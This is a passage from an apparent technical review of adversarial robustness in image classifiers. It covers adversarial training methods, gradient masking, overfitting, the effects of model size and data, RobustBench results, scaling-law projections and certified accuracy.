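In the same paper, a shallow radial basis function network misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, compared with 99.9% for a linear classifier. Its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 79.3% for the linear classifier. But the network's units generalized poorly because their outputs change too much under even ordinary variation in the input. Deeper versions were hard to train and fitted even their training data poorly.

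### One-step training on photographs

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet. They replaced half of each training batch with adversarial images, each made by taking a single gradient step towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. They drew the step size, ε, at random for each image, up to 16 on the 255-point brightness scale, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that value.

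The table gives accuracy at ε = 16. The iterative attacks change each pixel by one step of brightness at a time.

| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The network was almost as accurate against the attack used in training as on clean images, but it was no better than an undefended network against iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on examples from iterative attacks but got no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

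"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" also reports a problem with training on the fast gradient sign method, which uses the correct label to compute the perturbation. The trained network classified 87.0% of attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones, even though an attack should not make images easier to classify. The paper's explanation, called label leaking, is that a single step produces such a simple and predictable pattern that the network can learn to read the correct label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks and with one-step attacks that did not use the correct label.

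When re-examined, the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 leaked the labels of 79 of the 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3, too few to explain its resistance to adversarial examples. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack does not use the correct label, and argues that it is a natural result of one-step adversarial training. If so, keeping the correct label out of the attack would not fully prevent it.

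### Masked gradients

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin et al., 2017) explained why one-step adversarial training fails. In a one-step attack, the perturbation depends entirely on the gradient at the original image. A sufficiently expressive network can then reach a low training loss either by being robust or by having a misleading gradient, which makes the attack produce harmless perturbations.

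A small ripple in a network's output can make a one-step attack miss an adversarial example. Suppose the correct label's lead over its closest rival is 1 − 10t when an attacker shifts the input by t in some direction. At ε = 0.2, a one-step attack follows the downward slope to t = 0.2, where the lead is −1 and the network is wrong. If a ripple only 0.02 high around t = 0 is steep enough to make the lead rise with t there, the attack moves to t = −0.2 instead, where the lead is 3. The network is still wrong at t = 0.2, but the training loss is now low.

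A few extra ReLU units can make a ripple like this, so more capacity can make the problem worse. These ripples are harmless in a network that is uniformly close to a robust function, but in one-step training they hide large errors elsewhere.

Tramèr and colleagues found signs of this in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The loss from a one-step attack was 19% of the loss from a strong iterative attack on a standard network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradient had become a poor guide to where the loss was high. The loss was not flatter around the images, since the average gradient was larger than the standard network's.

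They then designed an attack that first changes every pixel by ε/2 in a random direction and then takes a gradient step with the remaining ε/2. The random step moves the image away from the ripple. The adversarially trained network's error rate was 26.6% under the original one-step attack and 64.8% under this one. An attack that took two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random direction was a more useful first step than the gradient at the original image.

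The adversarially trained network misclassified 36.3% of images perturbed to fool a different, undefended network, again more than under the one-step attack on its own gradients. The 2014 experiment on digits had shown the same pattern on a smaller scale, and Tramèr and colleagues cite that result as an early hint. They recommend also testing every defence with perturbations made for other networks.

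To fix this, they added perturbations made for other, fixed networks to the training set. Training cannot weaken these perturbations because it cannot change the networks they come from. For Inception v3, the highest error rate under attacks transferred from other networks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. But attackers who could see the weights and take several steps did about as well as before. Training with the random-start attack did not solve the problem either. On MNIST, the resulting network had over 90% accuracy under that attack but 18.0% under projected gradient descent with 20 steps.

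### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training takes much less computation than training against projected gradient descent, so researchers kept trying to make it work. Wong, Rice and Kolter succeeded in *Fast is better than free* (2020) by starting the attack from a random point and keeping the step from being too large. They also described a failure they called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under projected gradient descent suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. It is more likely without a random start, with too large a step, and with some learning-rate schedules and training lengths. Researchers can partly avoid it by testing the network on a small batch of training images with a stronger attack and stopping training when accuracy collapses.

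One-step training can produce much less robust networks than multi-step training. In one comparison in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), one-step training without a random start or early stopping ended with a robust accuracy of 0.00%, compared with 50.48% for ten-step projected gradient descent. Random starts did not prevent the collapse at larger perturbation sizes. At ε = 16/255, one-step training with random starts reached 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step training.

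Researchers disagree about why random starts help. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* points out that they shorten the average perturbation, and a linear approximation to the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. The collapse returns if the step is too large, which fits this explanation. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that training succeeds because the network can recover from a collapse. Its experiment used no random starts but switched to projected gradient descent for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while training with random starts alone collapsed for good after about 15,000 batches.

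Both explanations attribute the collapse to the attack used in training. Training against multi-step attacks produces robustness where training against one-step attacks fails, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the collapse.

### Training against projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues replaced the one-step attack with projected gradient descent from a random starting point. Unlike Kurakin and colleagues, they found that training on iterative attacks made networks resistant to those attacks.

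In the MNIST experiments, the attack used for training could change each pixel by up to 0.3 and took 40 steps per example. The network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. With standard training, it was 99.2% accurate on clean digits and 6.4% accurate under the fast gradient sign method. After adversarial training, it was 98.8% accurate on clean digits and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack tested, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

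Madry et al. found CIFAR-10 much harder than MNIST. They trained with ε = 8/255 and a seven-step attack on each example, and their best network was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under a 20-step attack. They called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", and expected larger networks to improve it.

Those figures might have been too high for the same reason as the earlier ones. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) checked nine defences accepted by the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, including this one. They found that seven relied on gradients being missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. They broke six of these completely and one partially, using perturbations no larger than the original papers allowed.

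They did this with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. For example, a defence might round each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot start. But because the rounded image is close to the original, the attacker can run the defence as usual and, when calculating the gradient, pretend that rounding leaves the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is inexact but good enough to find adversarial examples over many steps. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker can average gradients over many random draws.

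The defence of Mądry and colleagues retained 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. A better attack could still lower the figure, but the result is much stronger evidence of robustness than the earlier one-step results.

### What extra capacity does

Kurakin and colleagues had already varied the size of Inception v3 by multiplying the number of filters in every convolutional layer by factors from 0.5 to 2. A filter is a set of weights that the layer applies at every position in the image. They measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Without adversarial training, networks of intermediate size were the most robust. With adversarial training, the ratio under one-step attacks rose consistently with size and approached 1 for the largest networks. Because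 these networks were trained on one-step attacks, part of the improvement may have come from misleading gradients. Larger networks were usually more robust under iterative attacks too, but no network came near a ratio of 1.

Mądry and colleagues ran a better test because they trained and evaluated networks with projected gradient descent. On MNIST, they started with a small network that had two filters in the first layer, four in the second and 64 units in a fully connected layer. They repeatedly doubled these numbers until the network was 16 times as wide. They trained each size on clean digits, on fast gradient sign examples and on projected gradient descent examples, with ε = 0.3.

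The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against projected gradient descent, they gave every digit the same label. This can happen because, if training cannot produce a robust network, ignoring the input can give a lower loss under attack than classifying clean digits accurately. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. A network that is accurate on clean digits, but assigns the correct label a probability of 1% on nine out of ten attacked ones, has a loss of at least 0.9 × 4.6, or about 4.1. Wider networks did not fail in this way, and their loss under attack fell as width increased.

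Mądry and colleagues attribute the collapse to low capacity. The experiment is consistent with that, but it doesn't show whether the network has no robust weights or training fails to find them, because extra width could help in either case.

The CIFAR-10 experiment compared a standard residual network with one whose main layers had ten times as many filters. A convolutional layer has weights for every pair of input and output filters, so most layers of the wide network had about a hundred times as many weights. The table gives accuracy on test images and the average loss on the examples used in training.

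| Training | Network | Clean images | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Standard | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| Fast gradient sign | Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| Fast gradient sign | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| Projected gradient descent | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
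| Projected gradient descent | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Width alone improved robustness very little. With standard training, the wide network had a robust accuracy of 3.5%. With one-step training, both networks had a robust accuracy of zero. Both were also more accurate on one-step attacks than on clean images, which is a sign of label leaking. The wide network fitted its one-step training examples better than the narrow one, so its extra capacity helped it meet a training objective that did not require robustness.

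When trained against projected gradient descent, the narrow network had a loss of 1.11, meaning that it gave the correct label of an attacked training image a geometric mean probability of about 33%. It could not fit even the images it trained on. The wide network's loss was about fifty times smaller, and it gave the correct label a probability of about 98%. The larger network could therefore represent a function that resists the training attack around the training images, which is the kind of improvement the universal approximation argument predicts.

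On test images, robust accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. Clean accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points, so the wide network was better overall, but most of its improvement in fitting attacked training images did not carry over to attacked test images.

### Is MNIST a special case?

MNIST has an unusually simple robust solution, so the results on it may not show that a large enough network and a strong enough attack in training solve the problem in general. Tramèr and colleagues note that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly black or white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. If one rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can change the rounded value of at most those 6%, or about 47 of the 784 pixels. A network with rounded inputs and no adversarial training had an error rate of at most 11.4% under an iterative attack,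 similar to the adversarially trained network.

Mądry and colleagues examined their MNIST network and found that its first layer had learned to threshold the pixels. Adversarial training had therefore discovered a good solution without being given it. However, Schmidt and colleagues found that thresholding does not carry over to CIFAR-10.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) uses the MNIST network to dispute the claim that capacity improves robustness. It argues that the network leaves much of its capacity unused, since the entire first layer only scales and thresholds its input, and that unneeded capacity is a liability. This is a fair criticism of generalizing from MNIST, but it does not account for the CIFAR-10 results, where the narrow network fitted its attacked training images badly and the wide one fitted them well.

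### Robust overfitting

The wide CIFAR-10 network was much more robust on training images than on test images. When the network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the image adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total loss. The average loss on the attacked training images was 0.0218, so the error rate on them was at most 0.0218/0.69, or about 3%. Under the same seven-step attack, the error rate on test images was 50%, so the robust generalization gap was at least 47 percentage points. On clean test images, the error rate was 12.7%.

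In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured robust error on training and test images throughout adversarial training. Error on the training images kept falling. Error on the test images fell at first, and briefly again after the first cut in the learning rate, but then rose for most of the remaining training, so the final network was less robust on new images than an earlier version. They called this robust overfitting and found it on several image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In standard training, by contrast, continuing long after the network fits its training data usually does little harm to accuracy on new images.

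Stopping training at the best point recovered the lost robustness. According to Rice and colleagues, this simple step matched the gains of almost all previously published refinements to adversarial training. Other common remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, did not do significantly better on their own.

The decline occurs as the network becomes better at resisting attacks around the training images in ways that do not apply to new ones. Schmidt and colleagues' two-class model and some theoretical models of adversarial training show the same pattern. A shortage of capacity cannot explain the decline, because the network has the same number of weights before and after it, and neither can a failure to minimize the training loss, which continues to fall.

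These experiments also help diagnose why training failed to produce a robust network. If robust error is high on the training images, a larger network or a better optimizer may help. If robust error is high on new images but low on the training images, the network already has enough capacity to fit them. It is then more promising to add data or to use training that favors a different network among those that fit the data, although a larger network can still help if it generalizes better.

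### Fragile features in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes that standard training produces fragile networks because the data contain patterns that predict the label well but that small perturbations can reverse. Standard training rewards accuracy, so networks learn to use these patterns along with more robust ones. In the task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, the thousands of weak features together form such a pattern, while the one strong feature is robust.

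Their main experiment started with ordinary photographs and a network with standard training. For a photograph of a dog, they might choose the label "cat", perturb the photograph slightly until the network classified it as a cat, and add it to a new training set with that label. They did this to every photograph, so the new training set looked almost entirely mislabelled to a person.

A second network was trained only on images that had been perturbed to fool a first network and labelled with the first network's wrong answers. It did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. The second network had never seen a normal cat labelled "cat", so it must have learned something about real cats from the perturbations. If the perturbations had only exploited accidental quirks of the first network, they would not have helped the second one recognize real photographs.

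The experiment shows that at least some adversarial perturbations, though not necessarily all, contain real information about the class. It also suggests why extra capacity does not make networks robust under standard training: a larger network can use fragile patterns more effectively, and the training loss does not penalize this.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis offer a rival account based on how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can store only 20 features at right angles to one another. If few features are present in any one input, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps cause little interference on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit them by slightly activating many features, much as in Allen-Zhu and Li's theoretical model of mixed features.

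Gorton and Lewis tested this idea by training 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. As features became rarer, the networks packed more of them into the 20 units and generally became more vulnerable to perturbations one-tenth as long as the input. But vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, which suggests that their arrangement matters as well as how many are packed in.

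They also tested the reverse direction. Adversarial training made the small networks store fewer features at a given level of rarity, and it roughly halved the average interference between features in the networks they compared. Because these experiments changed each factor in turn and measured the other, they are good evidence of a causal link in the small networks.

The evidence from realistic networks is less direct, because nobody knows an image classifier's true features or how to change its amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to ImageNet classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoder could reconstruct its activity with a given number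 of features, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition.

They also counted the features active in each layer. In the last of the four main stages, clean images activated an average of 126 features, and images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. Fast gradient sign examples activated only 128, although they activated more than clean images in the earlier stages. An attack that works by activating many interfering features should produce an increase like the one seen with projected gradient descent.

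Gorton and Lewis say they could not think of another reason for the better reconstructions, but the account of Ilyas and colleagues seems to supply one. If adversarial training makes a classifier stop using fragile patterns, the classifier has fewer features to represent, and an autoencoder should reconstruct its activity more accurately. The better reconstructions would then result from robustness and would not show that superposition had caused the fragility. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their measures are indirect and that adversarial examples may have several causes.

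The relabelling experiment does not decide between the two accounts either. Gorton and Lewis argue that a perturbation that works through superposition activates combinations of features that the network uses, so a second network could learn something useful from it. Both accounts may be partly right, since real images can contain fragile patterns and a network can store fragile and robust patterns in overlapping directions. In the small networks, however, every feature is equally important and there are no labels to predict, so their vulnerability must come from how they store features.

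If fragile patterns in the data are the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, a network of any size has to give up useful information to become robust. If the main cause is instead superposition, the network has to give up some of the compression that lets it act like a much larger one, so it would need more units to do the same work. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10, the narrow network lost 13.3 percentage points of clean accuracy and the wide one lost 7.9. The smaller loss in the wide network fits the superposition account, but both networks lost accuracy, as they would if robustness meant discarding useful patterns.

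## How far robust accuracy has risen with scale

When Mądry and colleagues widened their CIFAR-10 network, its robust accuracy on new images rose by only about two percentage points. Researchers have since used much larger networks, much larger training sets and much more computation, and robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 has risen from 44% to 75%. Much of the rise came from adding training images, and larger networks have helped mainly when they were trained on more images.

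### How RobustBench measures robustness

Most of the figures below come from AutoAttack, which RobustBench runs on every model it lists. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning, and an image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Two are versions of projected gradient descent with different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, so misleading gradients do not affect it.

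A fixed set of attacks can miss the weaknesses of a particular defence, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each model by its lowest known robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a defence that suppresses small variations in a network's hidden values, had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench in April 2026, at 75.28%. An adaptive attack lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's 73.71%. Another defence's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers attacked it with perturbations made for the network it was based on.

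### CIFAR-10 from 2017 to 2026

The table shows the main steps at 8/255. The last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from the RobustBench leaderboard of April 2026. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width. A vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into patches and learns how they relate.

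| Year | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Other photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
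| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 74.97% appears to be the highest published result as of December 2026. Progress has slowed. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the newest models on RobustBench dated from 2024. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, still gives the 2024 result as the state of the art.

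Robust networks have also become more accurate on clean images, but they are still less accurate than ordinary ones. Bunzel puts the best ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy at 99.50%, compared with an average of 93.65% for the ten most robust networks. Part of the difference comes from the choice of architecture. Across all the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, clean accuracy is on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

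### Size, data and training

The effect of each change is clearest in comparisons within a single paper. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), replacing a WideResNet-34-20 with a WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy by 0.3 points, from 56.82% to 57.14%, when both were trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Adding other photographs to the training data raised the larger network's robust accuracy by 8.7 points. With those photographs, the larger network also scored 3.1 points higher than a WideResNet-28-10.

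A small network trained on enough images can beat a large one trained on fewer. In 2021, a ResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images reached 58.50% robust accuracy. The WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million parameters, over twenty times as many, reached 57.14% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Under the law of robustness, a network needs about 154 million parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly on CIFAR-10, and the larger network already had more than that.

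Wu and colleagues varied size and training time separately. They started with a ViT-B/2 that reached 71.31% after 2,000 passes, or epochs.

- A larger ViT-L/2, trained for as long, reached 72.17%.
- The original network, trained for 6,000 epochs, reached 72.52%.
- The larger network, trained for 10,000 epochs, reached 74.97%.

Generated images made a much bigger difference. They raised the robust accuracy of a ViT-B/2 under a 40-step attack from 56.9% with CIFAR-10 images alone to 73.8% with nine generated images for every original.

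The generators that produced these images were trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and RobustBench does not count their output as extra data. The original photographs, together with the assumptions built into the generator, must therefore have contained enough information for a robust accuracy above 70%, although earlier networks did not extract it. Part of the shortfall that seemed to come from a lack of data was thus due to the training method, which worked better when the network had to resist attacks around millions of different images instead of the same 50,000.

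Better training techniques have helped small networks too. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with fast adversarial training, six points above the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues. About half of the training runs collapsed without a safeguard against catastrophic overfitting, but none of the four runs with it did. The optimizer can matter just as much. Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2 reached a clean accuracy of 94.35% with one optimizer and only 75.06% with another.

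### ImageNet

The standard ImageNet benchmark allows changes of up to 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 47.60% robust accuracy for its largest network. By 2023 the best result was 59.6%, from a network with 197 million parameters. Some of that progress came from design. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that small changes to the architecture, especially the first layers, and to the training scheme had a significant effect.

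Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, then reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images. Their network had about a billion parameters, five times as many as earlier networks, and was trained on more than a billion captioned web images, about a thousand times as many as ImageNet's usual training set has. To limit the computation, they did most of the training on small images with a two-step attack, then finished briefly on larger images with a three-step attack.

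The 71.0% appears to be the highest published ImageNet result as of December 2026, although RobustBench does not list it. The top RobustBench entry in July 2026 scored 62.12%, according to Bunzel. That entry also uses MeanSparse, and its score comes from AutoAttack alone, so an adaptive attack might lower it.

Wang and colleagues ran smaller experiments that help separate the effects of model size, data and training time. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step attack.

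| Network | Largest training collection | Images processed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.3 million images | 294 million | 53.0% |
| Large | 1.3 million | 294 million | 55.0% |
| Huge | 1.3 million | 294 million | 54.8% |
| Large | 13 million | 294 million | 56.1% |
| Large | 13 million | 827 million | 58.3% |
| Huge | 13 million | 827 million | 60.5% |
| Large | 400 million | 2.6 billion | 62.2% |
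| Huge | 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 68.2% |

With 1.3 million images, switching from the large network to the huge one more than tripled the computation and slightly lowered robust accuracy. With 13 million images and longer training, the same switch raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the huge network trained on smaller images in the second case. Still, it fits the CIFAR-10 results, where extra capacity helped more when there was more data.

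Training the large network on 13 million images instead of 1.3 million raised its robust accuracy by 1.1 points, even with the total number of images processed held constant. Training longer on the 13 million images added another 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were levelling off at the largest scale they tried.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far this could go on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss on test images with curves such as

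L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the results. The loss combines errors on clean and attacked images. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were infinite. The researchers also let B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. The resulting curve accurately predicted the loss on two sets of images they had not used to fit it.

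If the training set stays the same, a larger network can reduce only the first term. For high-quality images, the fitted exponents imply that ten times the compute should go with about 3.0 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. Capacity and data therefore mattered about equally in these experiments.

By this standard, the record network of 2023, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. The researchers used the same amount of computation, but more images, to train a network with 79 million parameters. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 network. They then used more computation to train the WideResNet-94-16 that reached 73.71%.

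The fitted curve flattens at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations. If the estimate is right, scale alone will not bring these methods to human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 with any realistic amount of computation.

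There is good reason to doubt the exact numbers. By the paper's formula for training compute, the runs behind the curve used between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a range of about a thousandfold. The projection extends the curve by a further factor of several billion.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the kind of curve fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three curves to the same set of results. Two included a minimum loss E, estimated at about 0.55, that no amount of scale could reduce. The third, a simple power law with no minimum, predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below that minimum. The existing runs are too small to settle which curve is right.

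Even a perfect fit would describe only one way of training one family of networks. A different architecture or algorithm can have a different curve, as the vision transformers of Wu and colleagues may. The curve records only what training found, so it cannot rule out better weights, and steady improvement with scale does not show that a sufficiently large network would become fully robust.

### Attacked images that no longer show their class

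To check whether a ceiling near 90% is plausible, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the AI model GPT-4 each label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of these images. If they had also correctly labelled the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%.

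The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Some had become too unclear to recognize. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the picture look like another class, and most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network.

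People could not reliably recover the original label of every attacked image, which weakens the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer. It also qualifies the argument that human vision proves a robust classifier exists for this task. An attack can change the right answer even though the CIFAR-10 classes are far apart, because an image can look like a frog without being close to any frog in the dataset.

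Invalid images account for only part of the shortfall. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The network misclassified 1,902 images, about 19% of the test set, that still showed their original class well enough to count as valid.

The agreement between the human estimate and the fitted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. People misclassified some of the unattacked versions of the 2,629 images, which accounts for roughly 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points between their accuracy and 100%. The attacks also targeted one particular network, not people. Attacks on a more robust network would produce different perturbations, which might leave more or fewer images recognizable to people. The 90% figure comes from only three participants, all from the research team, so it is best read as a rough estimate.

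### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of images for which someone has proved that the network's label stays correct under every permitted perturbation. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while AutoAttack gives an upper bound. The two bounds are close for one small network on RobustBench, which has a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%. But this network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and the leaderboard's most robust networks have no comparable proofs.

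Hwang and colleagues report that ordinary networks reach over 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best provably robust ones reach less than 63%. The lower figure appears to be for changes of at most 2/255 in the maximum norm, a quarter of the usual limit. Their theorem rules out limited expressiveness as the reason for the gap.

Many newer results use networks with a limited Lipschitz constant and measure perturbations by their Euclidean length. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists a 2023 network with 236 million parameters and a certified accuracy of 64.8% for perturbations of length up to 36/255, and a 2022 network with 49.0% at 108/255. The LipNeXt architecture, which has been scaled to billions of parameters, improves on earlier networks at every length tested except 108/255 on CIFAR-10. These two lengths, about 0.14 and 0.42, are small compared with the length of 1.74 that results from changing every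 value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255.

Scale has a similar effect on certified networks. When the LipNeXt researchers enlarged their network further without adding data, its clean accuracy rose but its certified accuracy fell, which they attribute to robust overfitting on a small dataset. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that generated images also help certified networks, adding up to 8 points. The review also cites a study by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. That trend cannot continue for long, because seven doublings would take a network from 65% to 100%.

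## Attacks that training did not cover

Most of the gains from scale came when networks were trained and tested on the same kind of perturbation, a small change to each pixel. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist only the perturbations that the training attack generates, but an attacker could also rotate the picture, add fog to it or change it in a way that nobody has anticipated.

### Why universal approximation cannot choose the perturbations

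A universal approximation theorem applies to a target function chosen in advance, and which attacks the network withstands depends on that function. One continuous function might give an image the same label after any change of up to 8/255 per pixel but a different label after a small rotation, while another gives the same label in both cases. Networks can approximate either function, so the theorem gives no reason to expect training to produce the more robust one.

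Robustness to small pixel changes does not imply robustness to other changes people would call small. If a picture has a sharp edge between black and white, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along the edge by the full range of brightness, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. The shifted picture is as far from the original in the maximum norm as any image can be, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

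One could enlarge the perturbation set to include shifts and rotations. If some continuous function classifies all the perturbed inputs correctly by a clear margin, some network does too. But somebody still has to decide which changes preserve the correct label, which depends on what the labels mean to people.

### Transfer between kinds of perturbation

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and trained each network against one type of attack at one strength. Of the five types, three limited the size of the change, one in the maximum norm, one in the Euclidean norm and one in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The fourth altered the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, and the fifth warped the image elastically.

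Training against strong elastic warping generally made networks more accurate under that attack but less accurate under every other type. Networks trained on Euclidean-norm attacks did slightly worse against maximum-norm attacks than networks trained on maximum-norm attacks, but better against all other attacks.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), a later paper by the same researchers, introduced a benchmark for attacks that a defender has not prepared for. They added attacks that imitate fog, snow and patterned noise, and tested 48 adversarially trained networks. A network's score against an attack is its accuracy across six attack strengths, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. The unforeseen score averages this over six attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and patterned noise.

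| Training | Clean accuracy | Maximum-norm score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Maximum norm, up to 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Maximum norm, up to 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Maximum norm, up to 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean norm, best strength | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both norms, best strengths | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training helped a great deal against attacks it had not included. But raising the maximum-norm limit from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the score against maximum-norm attacks by 17 points and lowered the score against unforeseen attacks by about 5. Tests using only maximum-norm attacks would have missed this drop. Training in both norms took twice as much computation as training in the Euclidean norm alone and added only 0.2 points.

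Without adversarial training, larger networks were only slightly more robust. The unforeseen score was 12.0 for a ResNet-18, 13.2 for a ResNet-50 and 13.4 for a much larger ResNeXt-101. Training the ResNeXt on about a billion images raised its score to 19.0. Mixing simple random distortions into the training images takes less compute, and it raised the ResNet-50's score to 23.2 and improved its clean accuracy. The strongest attacks in this benchmark are plainly visible, so its scores are not comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255.

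### When two kinds of robustness conflict

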